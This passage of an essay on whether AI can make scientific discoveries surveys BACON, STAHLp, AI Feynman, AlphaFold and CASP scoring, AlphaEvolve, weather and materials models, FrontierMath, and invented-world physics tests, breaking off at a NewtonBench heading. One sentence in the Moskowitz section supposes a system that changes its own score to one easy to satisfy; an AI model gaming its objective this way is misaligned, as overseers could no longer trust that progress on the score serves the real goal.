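He suspects that the designers set up the rules to find the answer they wanted. But a curve of this kind can pass through any three points at different distances, and this one does not fit the real planets. It gives Mercury, at a distance of 0.387, a period slightly less than zero.

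Heeffer's example from optics is more convincing. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle in the air divided by the sine of its angle in the water is constant. The designers gave BACON.4 the sines and not the angles, which was most of the discovery. For many centuries the main authority on the subject was a table of angles by Ptolemy. Heeffer found that a simple formula fits its figures for air and water perfectly. If i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, measured in degrees from the vertical, the formula is:

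r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

At 80 degrees, both the formula and Ptolemy's table give 50 degrees, but the true law gives about 47.6. Someone had apparently adjusted the measurements so that each step in the table was half a degree smaller than the one before. A program that treated the table as accurate would have found a law that fit it perfectly but was wrong. Kepler, who used a very similar table, noticed that its author must have tampered with the figures.

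BACON did form some new concepts. If you mix a kilogram of water at 20°C with a kilogram of water at 100°C, you get water at 60°C. If the hot liquid is mercury, the mixture only reaches about 22.6°C. A formula that contains only masses and temperatures cannot explain the difference. BACON.4 responded by giving each substance a number of its own, with 1 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. It then found that the same numbers worked when it combined the substances in other ways. Physicists call this number specific heat, and it was not among the variables the program started with. The temperature of a mixture is then:

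T = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) / (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the specific heats, M₁ and M₂ the masses, and T₁ and T₂ the starting temperatures.

Such programs can therefore create a concept. But the designers had already chosen mass, temperature and the kind of substance as the relevant variables, and which values of them the program should try. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that BACON could not change its experiments in response to what it observed.

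### STAHLp and the discovery of oxygen

Chemists in the 18th century worked mostly without equations, so imitating them takes a different kind of program. In *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, Rose and Langley (1986) presented STAHLp, which uses a list of reactions to work out what substances are made of. They tested it on the dispute over phlogiston, which rusting metals were also supposed to lose.

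When chemists heated mercury in air, it turned into a powder they called calx of mercury (now mercury oxide). In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated the calx more strongly and got back mercury and a colourless gas. STAHLp received these events as two beliefs, the first of which already assumes the phlogiston theory:

1. Mercury → calx of mercury + phlogiston
2. Calx of mercury → mercury + oxygen

The program uses the first belief to replace "mercury" in the second, so that calx of mercury turns into calx of mercury, phlogiston and oxygen. Cancelling the calx from both sides leaves phlogiston and oxygen that come from nothing, so at least one of the beliefs must be wrong. The program evaluates four corrections and calculates a penalty for each by counting how many important beliefs it would affect.

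| Correction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change 2 to: calx + phlogiston + oxygen → mercury + oxygen | 1 |
| Change 2 to: calx + phlogiston → mercury | 1 |
| Change 1 to: mercury + oxygen → calx | 2 |
| Remove phlogiston from 1 and oxygen from 2 | 2 |

The third correction, the one Antoine Lavoisier made, scores worse than the first two because the first belief also supports the program's account of what mercury is made of. STAHLp would therefore pick one of the first two at random, and both keep phlogiston. Battleday and Gershman write that the program chooses oxygen, but by Rose and Langley's own scoring it does not. Rose and Langley write that their system "does not account for 'revolutionary science.'" They suggest that a later version could keep the rejected corrections in memory and adopt one after enough new contradictions had pointed to it. Zytkow and Simon (1986), in *A Theory of Historical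 Discovery*, were more confident about STAHL, the program's predecessor, concluding that the same reasoning mechanisms account for several historical achievements, including Lavoisier's oxygen theory.

Even a program that chose the third correction would have done only a small part of Lavoisier's work, because its input already contained oxygen as a substance that could take part in a reaction. Battleday and Gershman describe what had to change before a chemist could write that input. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air had chemical properties. Lavoisier treated air as part of chemistry and began to measure changes in its volume as well as the weight of solids and liquids. When his results did not agree, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities, and he needed new equipment to tell them apart. He found that calx of mercury gave off one gas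 when he heated it with charcoal and another, which he named oxygen, when he heated it alone.

Lavoisier also changed the meaning of "element". Chemists had regarded earth, water, air and fire as the basic ingredients of matter. For Lavoisier, an element was any substance that chemists could isolate but not break down with the tools they had, so carbon became an element and ordinary air became a mixture. He also insisted that the total weight before a reaction must equal the total weight afterwards. Other chemists accepted this as a general principle but seldom used it in calculations, partly because they did not weigh the gases. The rule gave Lavoisier a way to tell a good account of a reaction from a bad one. Battleday and Gershman compare it to the function that a machine-learning program optimises, which Lavoisier had to invent but STAHLp's designers built into their program.

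Rose and Langley also chose two statements from the many, sometimes conflicting, ones that chemists believed at the time. For instance, chemists had little good evidence that metals other than lead gained weight when they turned into a calx. A chemist had to decide which of these statements to take seriously before anything like STAHLp's contradiction could appear.

### AI Feynman and the law of gravity

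AI Feynman is a much more powerful program, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020. It searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers, a method called symbolic regression. According to Battleday and Gershman, one of its tests was a table with a column for a force, F, and nine columns for the variables that might determine it: the masses of two objects, the three coordinates of each object, and Newton's constant G. The program found this formula:

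F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

This is Newton's law of gravity. The bottom line is the square of the distance between the objects.

The program began with the units of measurement. The two sides of a formula must have the same units, and because the table involves only mass, length and time, this requirement reduces the nine variables to six ratios. The program then trained a neural network to predict the force and used it to discover that moving both objects by the same amount does not change the force, so only the differences between their coordinates matter. It then split the problem into two factors and fitted a simple polynomial to each. It stopped when the error was small enough and checked its formula against the correct one.

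Nine variables allow an enormous number of formulas, so the search is impressive, but the table already contains most of Newton's framework. It has no columns for what the objects are made of, how hot they are, or what lies between them, because Newton had concluded that these things make no difference. It represents each object as a single point and is built on the assumption that gravity acts instantly across empty space. It includes G, which nobody would think to list before believing that the force was proportional to something. The program's strategies also rely on features that known laws of physics share, such as symmetry, and it starts with an analysis of units, a method Maxwell helped to invent.

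The table could not have led the program to Einstein's theory either. Its numbers fit Newton's law exactly, so they contain no sign of the bending of light near a large mass or of Mercury's unexplained motion.

### Whether choosing a representation is also a search

The philosopher David Chalmers and his colleagues Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made a general objection to programs of this kind in 1992. As Battleday and Gershman report it, the objection is that the designers know the answer before they begin, include only the relevant data, and arrange it so that the program's rules will extract the right law. This leaves out the hard part of the discovery, finding the right basic concepts.

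Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize in economics and helped to develop BACON, saw discovery as ordinary problem solving. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984), which he co-wrote, describes a discovery program as exploring a "problem space" with starting points, operations that lead from one possibility to another, and a test that shows when the program has reached its goal. Simon and his colleagues wanted to find methods sufficient to make such discoveries, rather than to explain the details of history. In *Computerized Creativity*, a review of their later book, the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote that for them there was "nothing mysterious about creativity".

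Simon's view can be extended to the choice of concepts, since a program could also search through possible sets of variables. BACON's introduction of specific heat is a small example. But the program would need a way to test whether a set of variables is good. For specific heat, the test was whether it made an equation work within a single experiment. The value of Lavoisier's decision to treat air as a chemical substance became clear only after years of further work. Battleday and Gershman add that the choice depends on which questions scientists find interesting or useful, and that a good supervisor teaches this to students along with technical skills.

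Language models have changed this debate because nobody has to prepare a table of data for them. A model trained on texts about thousands of scientific concepts can suggest variables that its user never thought of. But those texts also cover oxygen and general relativity, so they already contain the answers, even if nobody used hindsight to arrange the data. Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on texts from before a discovery.

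### Einstein's route to general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that language models lack an ability Einstein needed, the ability to jump from experience to axioms. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist begins with experience, jumps to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences to compare with experience.

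Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general pattern in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly improving at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that new axioms require.

His case against induction is that Einstein had very little to learn from. When Einstein started work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Most of the evidence for general relativity, including the measurements of starlight bending around the sun, came after Einstein finished the theory in 1915.

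Einstein began with a thought experiment. A person falling off a roof does not feel any gravity. And if someone is in a closed box accelerating upwards far out in space, objects they let go of will seem to fall to the floor, all at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and he made this an axiom of his new theory. Zahavy believes Einstein could do this because he could imagine the physical sensations, whereas a language model has only words. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems "world models", simulated environments in which they can act and see what happens.

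Zahavy concedes that AI could do much of the rest of the work. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations for general relativity, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought they disagreed with Newton's theory for weak gravity. Einstein took two years to recover. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly find this sort of mistake, and could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks an AI system could notice the contradiction between Maxwell's equations, in which the speed of light is constant, and Newton's idea of absolute time.

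This last concession weakens his argument, because it means that a machine could find a reason to look for a new theory even when the old one predicts almost everything correctly. Einstein had another clue. The mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object equals the mass that determines how strongly the object resists being pushed. Experimenters had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but in Newton's theory it was a coincidence. Neither clue was an error in a prediction, but both were available to anyone who read the physics of the time. Zahavy has good reasons to think that training on prediction errors would not have produced general relativity, but they do not rule out that a language model could have used these clues.

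He also rejects the idea that Einstein was looking for the shortest description of the data. The final theory is elegant, but Einstein reached it through curved geometry and several wrong equations, which made the theory more complicated before it became simpler. A system that required a shorter description at every step would have postulated the planet Vulcan instead. This is a good objection to a system that accepts only immediate improvements, but AlphaZero's search can follow a line of play that looks worse for several moves. The real difficulty is that Einstein had no estimate of where curved geometry would lead, whereas AlphaZero has an estimate of how the game will end.

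The claim about physical sensations has the least support. It relies mainly on Einstein's own account of how he thought, and other physicists may think differently. Even if Einstein needed to imagine falling, a machine might reach the same axiom in another way. Zahavy's essay is a position paper, with no experiment in which a language model tries to make the jump and fails.

### New solutions, new equations and new mathematics

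Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, look at what AI has contributed to physics so far. They sort discoveries into three rough categories:

- **Category A: a new solution or capability.** Transistors are a human example. AI examples include accurate predictions of protein structures and the weather.
- **Category B: a new equation or law.** Human examples include Kepler's laws. AI examples include a formula that estimates the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.
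- **Category C: a new mathematical framework.** Human examples include calculus and field theory. For AI, they put a question mark.

Shalyt and colleagues also see a trend away from the third category. Human physics moved from predicting patterns, as ancient astronomers did with eclipses, to laws like Kepler's, and then to theories based on general principles. The best-known AI work has moved in the opposite direction, from programs like BACON that produce equations to neural networks that predict very well without giving one. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this trend to researchers' incentives and do not think it is inevitable.

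They believe that generating new ideas is easy, and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth pursuing. One of their examples of AI creativity is an internal OpenAI model that disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields. The best physicists have a feeling for which ideas are promising, but they rarely write it down, so a model has little text to learn it from. Training also pushes language models towards answers that most people would find plausible, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

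The question mark means that Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery in the third category as of July 2026. This is weak evidence about the future, because such discoveries are rare and slow. Their human examples span more than three centuries, and a new framework only counts as a success once other researchers have found it useful. AI systems with general research skills have existed for only a few years. Shalyt and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are blurred. Karl Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations, for example, belongs in the first category, but it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood the whole theory.

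They even consider that the difficulty may lie in physics, which may have no simple, testable revolutions left. If AI systems could invent good theories in artificial worlds but not in ours, that would be a reason to take this idea seriously.

### Programs that choose their own variables

One reply to all these arguments is that some neural networks already form their own variables. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network to compress simulated positions of the sun and Mars, as seen from the Earth, into a few numbers and to predict later positions from those numbers. They found that the network was storing combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the sun. It had switched to a sun-centred description without being given the sun-centred angles.

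This partly answers the objection of Chalmers and his colleagues, because the useful variables were not in the input. But the researchers had chosen which bodies to include and had asked for a small number of variables that change in a simple way. Copernicus had to decide for himself that this kind of simplicity mattered more than agreement with the physics of his day.

More recent work is more ambitious. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) present a system meant to discover physical laws through concepts and without prior physical knowledge, though they describe their released code as a proof of concept. Shalyt and colleagues point to programs in particle physics that start with a theory known to work at low energies and search for deeper theories that would reduce to it. These programs vary the symmetries and the kinds of particle field, which are part of a theory's framework.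 They still search in a mathematical language that physicists created, but they show that choosing a framework can sometimes be turned into the easy problem.

Another reply is that most human scientists never match the work of Lavoisier, Maxwell or Einstein. Langley and Zytkow note that even discovering a new empirical law, the task they set for BACON, is rare among trained scientists. If a good physicist had to produce something like general relativity, almost no living physicist would qualify. AI could therefore surpass most scientists without making a discovery of that kind, but still fall short of the few who do.

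Battleday and Gershman think that ordinary researchers face the hard problem too, not only a few geniuses. Every graduate student has to decide what to work on without being given a list of functions to optimise. In 2024 they thought that existing AI systems could not take even modest steps like this. They made a partial exception for the AI Scientist, a program that proposes and tests its own ideas for improving machine-learning models, which they thought was arguably the first to address the hard problem. Modest steps are also much easier to study than scientific revolutions, because researchers take them all the time and often find out within months whether they chose a good question.

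## Scientific problems that come with a score

Battleday and Gershman's "easy problem" begins when people have agreed how to measure a good answer. Several parts of science have such a measure, and AI has made its best-known contributions there. Protein structure has the longest record, because researchers have run the same contest with much the same score since the 1990s.

### The CASP contest and AlphaFold 2

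A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. The order of the amino acids is easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli. Biologists have therefore long wanted to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids.

By the early 1990s several groups thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these groups may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and other scientists started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to rule this out. Every two years, the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet. Research groups submit predictions,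 and assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing which group made which prediction.

Since the third contest, the main score has been GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. It then works out the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and takes the average:

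GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If a protein has 100 amino acids, and 60 are within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 95 within 4 and all 100 within 8, the score is about 84. On a rough scale given by Lupas and colleagues, a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

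An older measure squares every error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose 90 of the 100 amino acids are exactly in place and the other 10 are 30 ångströms away. The older measure gives an error of about 9.5 ångströms, the same as for a prediction with every amino acid 9.5 ångströms out. GDT_TS gives the first prediction 90 and the second 0, so a group scores well for getting most of a structure right.

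The first contest went badly, and after some early gains, progress almost stopped between 2002 and 2016. An idea from evolution restarted it. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences of related proteins contain clues about which parts are in contact. From about 2010, researchers found better ways to separate these clues from other correlations, and neural networks then improved on their methods. In 2018, the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the contest.

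AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 contest. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best predictions from other groups were below 60. One assessor said the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check this with a receptor whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, because interpreting their X-ray measurements required a good first guess at its shape. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough for them to solve the structure. This is better evidence than the score alone, because the prediction was useful for something the contest did not measure.

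### What people supplied and what the score leaves out

AlphaZero produced its own training data by playing against itself, but AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that experimenters had deposited in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, about 170,000 of them by 2020. People also collected the sequences of related proteins, realised that correlated mutations were informative, and designed the score.

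Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem may still have been too hard for people because the answer depended on patterns too complicated for them to see. They could be right, but CASP results can't confirm it, because AlphaFold 2 competed against other programs and experts who used programs. Its victory shows that one way of building a predictor was much better than the others.

GDT_TS also measures the position of only one backbone carbon atom in each amino acid. It leaves out the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often determine what a protein binds to. It also doesn't measure how the protein reached its shape. Lupas and colleagues point out that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how its shape changes as conditions change, and which other molecules it recognises. They conclude that AlphaFold 2 solved the basic prediction problem for most proteins,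 but not the protein folding problem as a whole.

The score also treats the structure the experimenters reported as the only correct one for each protein. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes cases from the 2020 contest that test this assumption. NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) lets researchers infer a structure from how atoms respond to a magnetic field. One protein seemed to move extensively, and AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the NMR data less well than the experimenters' structure did. For another protein, researchers used the prediction to reanalyse the data and produced a revised structure that did better on other quality checks. A prediction that is more accurate than the experiment loses points wherever the two disagree, so GDT_TS becomes less informative as predictions approach the accuracy of experiments.

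### Protein prediction since 2020

The CASP organisers think progress has slowed again, as the 2024 results suggest a plateau (CASP, 2026). For single proteins, there was little left to gain. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that no method missed the overall fold of any target in 2024. On 12 single-chain proteins from that contest, AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5 and its successor AlphaFold 3 averaged 83.8, according to *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*.

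Other tasks remain much harder. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that predictions were only partially good for about half of the protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, and that over 30 percent of the complexes proved highly difficult. It calls predictions of how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein "totally unreliable". A group that relied mainly on an older method of fitting molecules together clearly beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies attached to their targets. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but that the difference disappeared when researchers ran AlphaFold 2 many more times and chose among the results.

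Many of the hard cases involve two surfaces that have only recently evolved to fit together, so there is no long record of correlated mutations to learn from. Even when a problem has a score, then, AI can do well at it only if the data contain the answer in some form.

The 2026 contest concentrated on these weaknesses. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for immune complexes such as antibodies with their targets. Their information came from the supercomputer centre itself. The team's system runs several prediction programs at once and picks the best structure. First places show that the system beat the other entrants, but not by how much, or whether the plateau has ended.

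General-purpose AI is still well behind the specialised programs at this task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 AI coding agents on predicting structures from the 2024 contest without using other neural networks. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9, enough for roughly the right overall shape. Without them, it scored 24.1, close to random. The agents came near AlphaFold 3 when the database contained a similar structure, but scored less than half as much when it did not. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models match or beat specialised programs on most of its computer tests of protein design, but that predicting a complete structure remains a clear weakness.

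### Searching for better programs with AlphaEvolve

CASP scores predictions every two years, but for some problems a computer can calculate a score in seconds. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, for such problems. The user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. A language model reads some of the best attempts so far and proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it, and stores the promising ones as starting points for further attempts. It keeps some variety among them so that the search does not get stuck improving a single idea.

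AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64, and a shortcut Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into one that needs only ordinary fractions. Anyone can check both methods by multiplying out the algebra.

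The matrix problem suits this loop unusually well because the goal is to use fewer multiplications and the score counts them, so going from 49 to 48 is an improvement. In most of empirical science, a program that can score thousands of attempts has to use a proxy for the goal.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting comes close to the ideal of an empirical science with a clear score, because forecasts can be checked within days and forecasters have kept records for decades. Traditional forecasts use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Machine-learned models learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of data. Its developers reported in 2023 that it was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in 90 percent of 1,380 comparisons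 across different variables, heights and forecast lengths. The European Centre has run its own machine-learned model alongside its traditional one since February 2025.

Even here, the choice of score causes problems. Developers trained GraphCast to minimise its squared errors, which favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. Suppose a town will get either no rain or 40 millimetres, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 millimetres always has a squared error of 400. A forecast of either 0 or 40 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, an average of 800. The model therefore learns to forecast 20 millimetres, even though that amount will not fall. For the same reason, GraphCast's maps become blurred when it forecasts several days ahead. Later systems such as GenCast produce many different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

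These models also depend on earlier work by meteorologists, who chose to describe the atmosphere by its temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations in the training data. GraphCast learned to predict these variables better than the traditional forecast, but it did not have to discover them.

### New materials and the problem of proxies

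GNoME, the DeepMind system that proposed 380,000 stable materials, had to rely on a proxy. Kohli writes that its developers trained it on about 48,000 known stable materials, and that it learned to approximate the laws of quantum chemistry, which are well understood but take a lot of computation to apply.

The system ranks a candidate by its energy. A compound counts as stable if no combination of other materials with the same ingredients would have lower energy. If a compound's energy is −1.00 units per atom and the best alternative has −0.98, the compound passes. If someone later finds an alternative at −1.03, the compound fails, although nothing about it has changed. The calculation also applies to a perfect crystal at absolute zero, and it does not cover how to make the material or what it would be good for.

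In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries contained scarce radioactive elements, which would make them impractical. The proxy does have some value, since DeepMind reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. But these are a small part of the list, and making a compound does not show that it is useful. Manyika, who leads research at Google, concedes in *Introductory Notes* (2026) that some computed breakthroughs in AI for science did not match reality.

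In medicine, a plausible proxy can fail badly. Moskowitz's *The Immortal Killifish Problem* describes a trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in heart attack survivors. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected suppressing the irregular beats to save lives. The trial included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been able to suppress. After ten months on average, 43 patients on the drugs had died from irregular heart rhythms, compared with 16 on a placebo. An AI system searching for drugs to suppress irregular beats would have ranked both very highly, and a better system would have made the same mistake. The researchers discovered the problem only because they also counted deaths.

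### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

Mathematicians need proxies less, because a proof that passes every check in Lean is correct. Tests for AI must still be constructed carefully. The research institute Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a test whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had found mistakes in many FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but mistakes on that scale could explain only a small part of the rise.

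A harder test uses problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions that Paul Erdős posed or studied. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with one attempt per problem and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68.

That result depends heavily on the limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026. It counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release that month of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, which did not have to keep to Epoch's budget. The 3 percent therefore measures what one model could do for a fixed price and underestimates what AI can do when a company spends more.

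Company announcements have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company admitted it had also tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. A fixed set of problems avoids this weakness because every failure lowers the score.

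Some of the claimed proofs also lack independent confirmation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that none of the ten results had been peer-reviewed, though Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős website, called them "big news". Many of the proofs in the October release come with Lean versions, which a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Lean also cannot check whether a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had only found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted his post. Lean is excellent for checking whether a theorem is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge whether it matters. Bloom chose the 68 problems because he thought a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's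 *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch relies on similar opinions for another set of open problems because mathematical results differ so much in significance.

### What a fixed score cannot reward

On set tasks, AI predicts the structure of a single protein better than every earlier method, and it beats traditional weather forecasts on most measures. This is the first sense of "surpass", and it applies to empirical science as well as to games. AI succeeded where people had already collected many correct answers, or where a computer could check attempts easily.

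These results provide much less evidence about whether AI can create new frameworks, the fourth sense, because a score is defined within an existing framework. Biologists took decades to accept that many proteins have no fixed shape. A system trained to raise its GDT_TS would have gained nothing by discovering this, and might have lost points for reporting it, because the score compares each prediction with a fixed structure.

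A fixed score still leaves room for some kinds of new idea. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver's account of how AlphaGo Zero learned the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Something similar may have begun in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI solution to an Erdős problem, related techniques had solved other important problems. Later researchers adopted these ideas, as the fourth sense requires, but the ideas were new ways to reach a goal that people had already set.

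Moskowitz suggests giving AI systems a second loop that checks whether progress on the score still serves the larger purpose, and changes the score if it does not. In the heart trial, this loop would have had to detect the deaths and stop treating the suppression of irregular beats as the goal. One objection is that a powerful enough system would not need a separate loop, because it could search over possible scores as well as possible answers. Moskowitz replies that such a search would be enormous and that the feedback would be rare and late, which is also the difficulty with Copernicus and Mercury. A system that can change its own score might also choose one that is easy to satisfy. Moskowitz admits that nobody can yet build a reliable version of the second loop.

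For now, people decide what the next score should be. CASP's organisers have expanded their tests of proteins that take several shapes, weather researchers have moved from single forecasts to ranges, and Epoch has turned to unsolved problems as its older problems became too easy. None of these projects asked an AI system to make that decision, so their results are not evidence that AI would be bad at it.

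## Experiments in invented worlds and simulated laboratories

AI Feynman had to work out Newton's law of gravity from a table of numbers, whereas a language model can reproduce it from its training data. To test whether a language model can discover a law from evidence, researchers need a law that cannot have appeared in that data, and they must know the law themselves to check the answer. Several groups have therefore invented worlds with their own laws of nature. A model observes one of these worlds or experiments in it, and the researchers compare the model's theory with the rules they wrote.

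### A world in which force sets speed

In our world, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so an object under a steady push keeps speeding up unless something resists it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity (F = mv). There, a steady push gives a steady speed, and an object stops as soon as the push does. An object that falls for three times as long falls three times as far, whereas under F = ma it would fall nine times as far.

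Zhang asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the physics of this world. Each attempt had four stages:

1. Induction: the model read 12 observations in everyday language, for instance that a block moves at its full pace from the instant a steady pull begins. It had to explain all of them with as few rules as possible. Zhang banned words such as "velocity", "mass" and "friction" to make it harder to fall back on ordinary physics.
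2. Formulation: the model rewrote its rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and a statement of where each rule holds.
3. Prediction: the model used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in new situations, including the numbers.
4. Review: the model looked for mistakes in its earlier answers.

Each stage took place in a new session, so the model had its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Two language models, Claude and GPT, judged the answers by criteria that Zhang had fixed in advance. If they disagreed too often, a person decided the disputed cases. To pass, a model had to succeed at each of the first three stages and organise its list of rules well. The review did not count towards the result.

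Zhang repeated the test in two other worlds. One follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the other, called Decay World, everything people can measure directly shrinks by 1 percent per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the spin of a top. Zhang did not judge how well the rules were organised in Decay World. Each model had five attempts in each world.

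| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

In the F = mv world, Gemini usually failed at induction because it read F = ma into the observations. GPT-5.5 stated the right rules in all five attempts, but three failed because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If Zhang had judged only the physics, nine of the 15 attempts would have passed. This is some evidence against Zahavy's view that language models are structurally incapable of getting from experience to new axioms, but it is not very strong, because F = mv is simple and close to what many people believed before Newton.

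Some failures in Aristotle's world also had more to do with wording than physics. Zhang marked Claude down for mentioning in one answer the modern result that a feather can fall just like an iron ball, although Claude mentioned it only to say it would not assume this. The pass rates in these two worlds therefore probably underestimate how much of the physics the models worked out.

The failures in Decay World are more serious. Of the models' 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models typically went wrong by assuming that energy decayed and calculating everything else from it. Suppose a spring starts with a swing of 10 centimetres. The swing itself loses 1 percent each second, so after 100 seconds it should be 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 centimetres. But a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so taking 1 percent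 off the energy each second gives about 6.1 centimetres. One of the observations from Decay World gave the figure of 3.7 centimetres, which contradicted the models' assumption. The models were looking for one quantity behind many phenomena, an approach that has worked very well for physicists in our world.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error in the physics, and in 22 of them the model's review reported no error. Such a system would need a reliable outside check on its work, and research often does not provide one quickly.

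Five attempts are too few to rank the models. Zhang also did not test any people, so nobody knows how many physics students would have passed under the same strict rules.

### Choosing the experiments in NewtonBench

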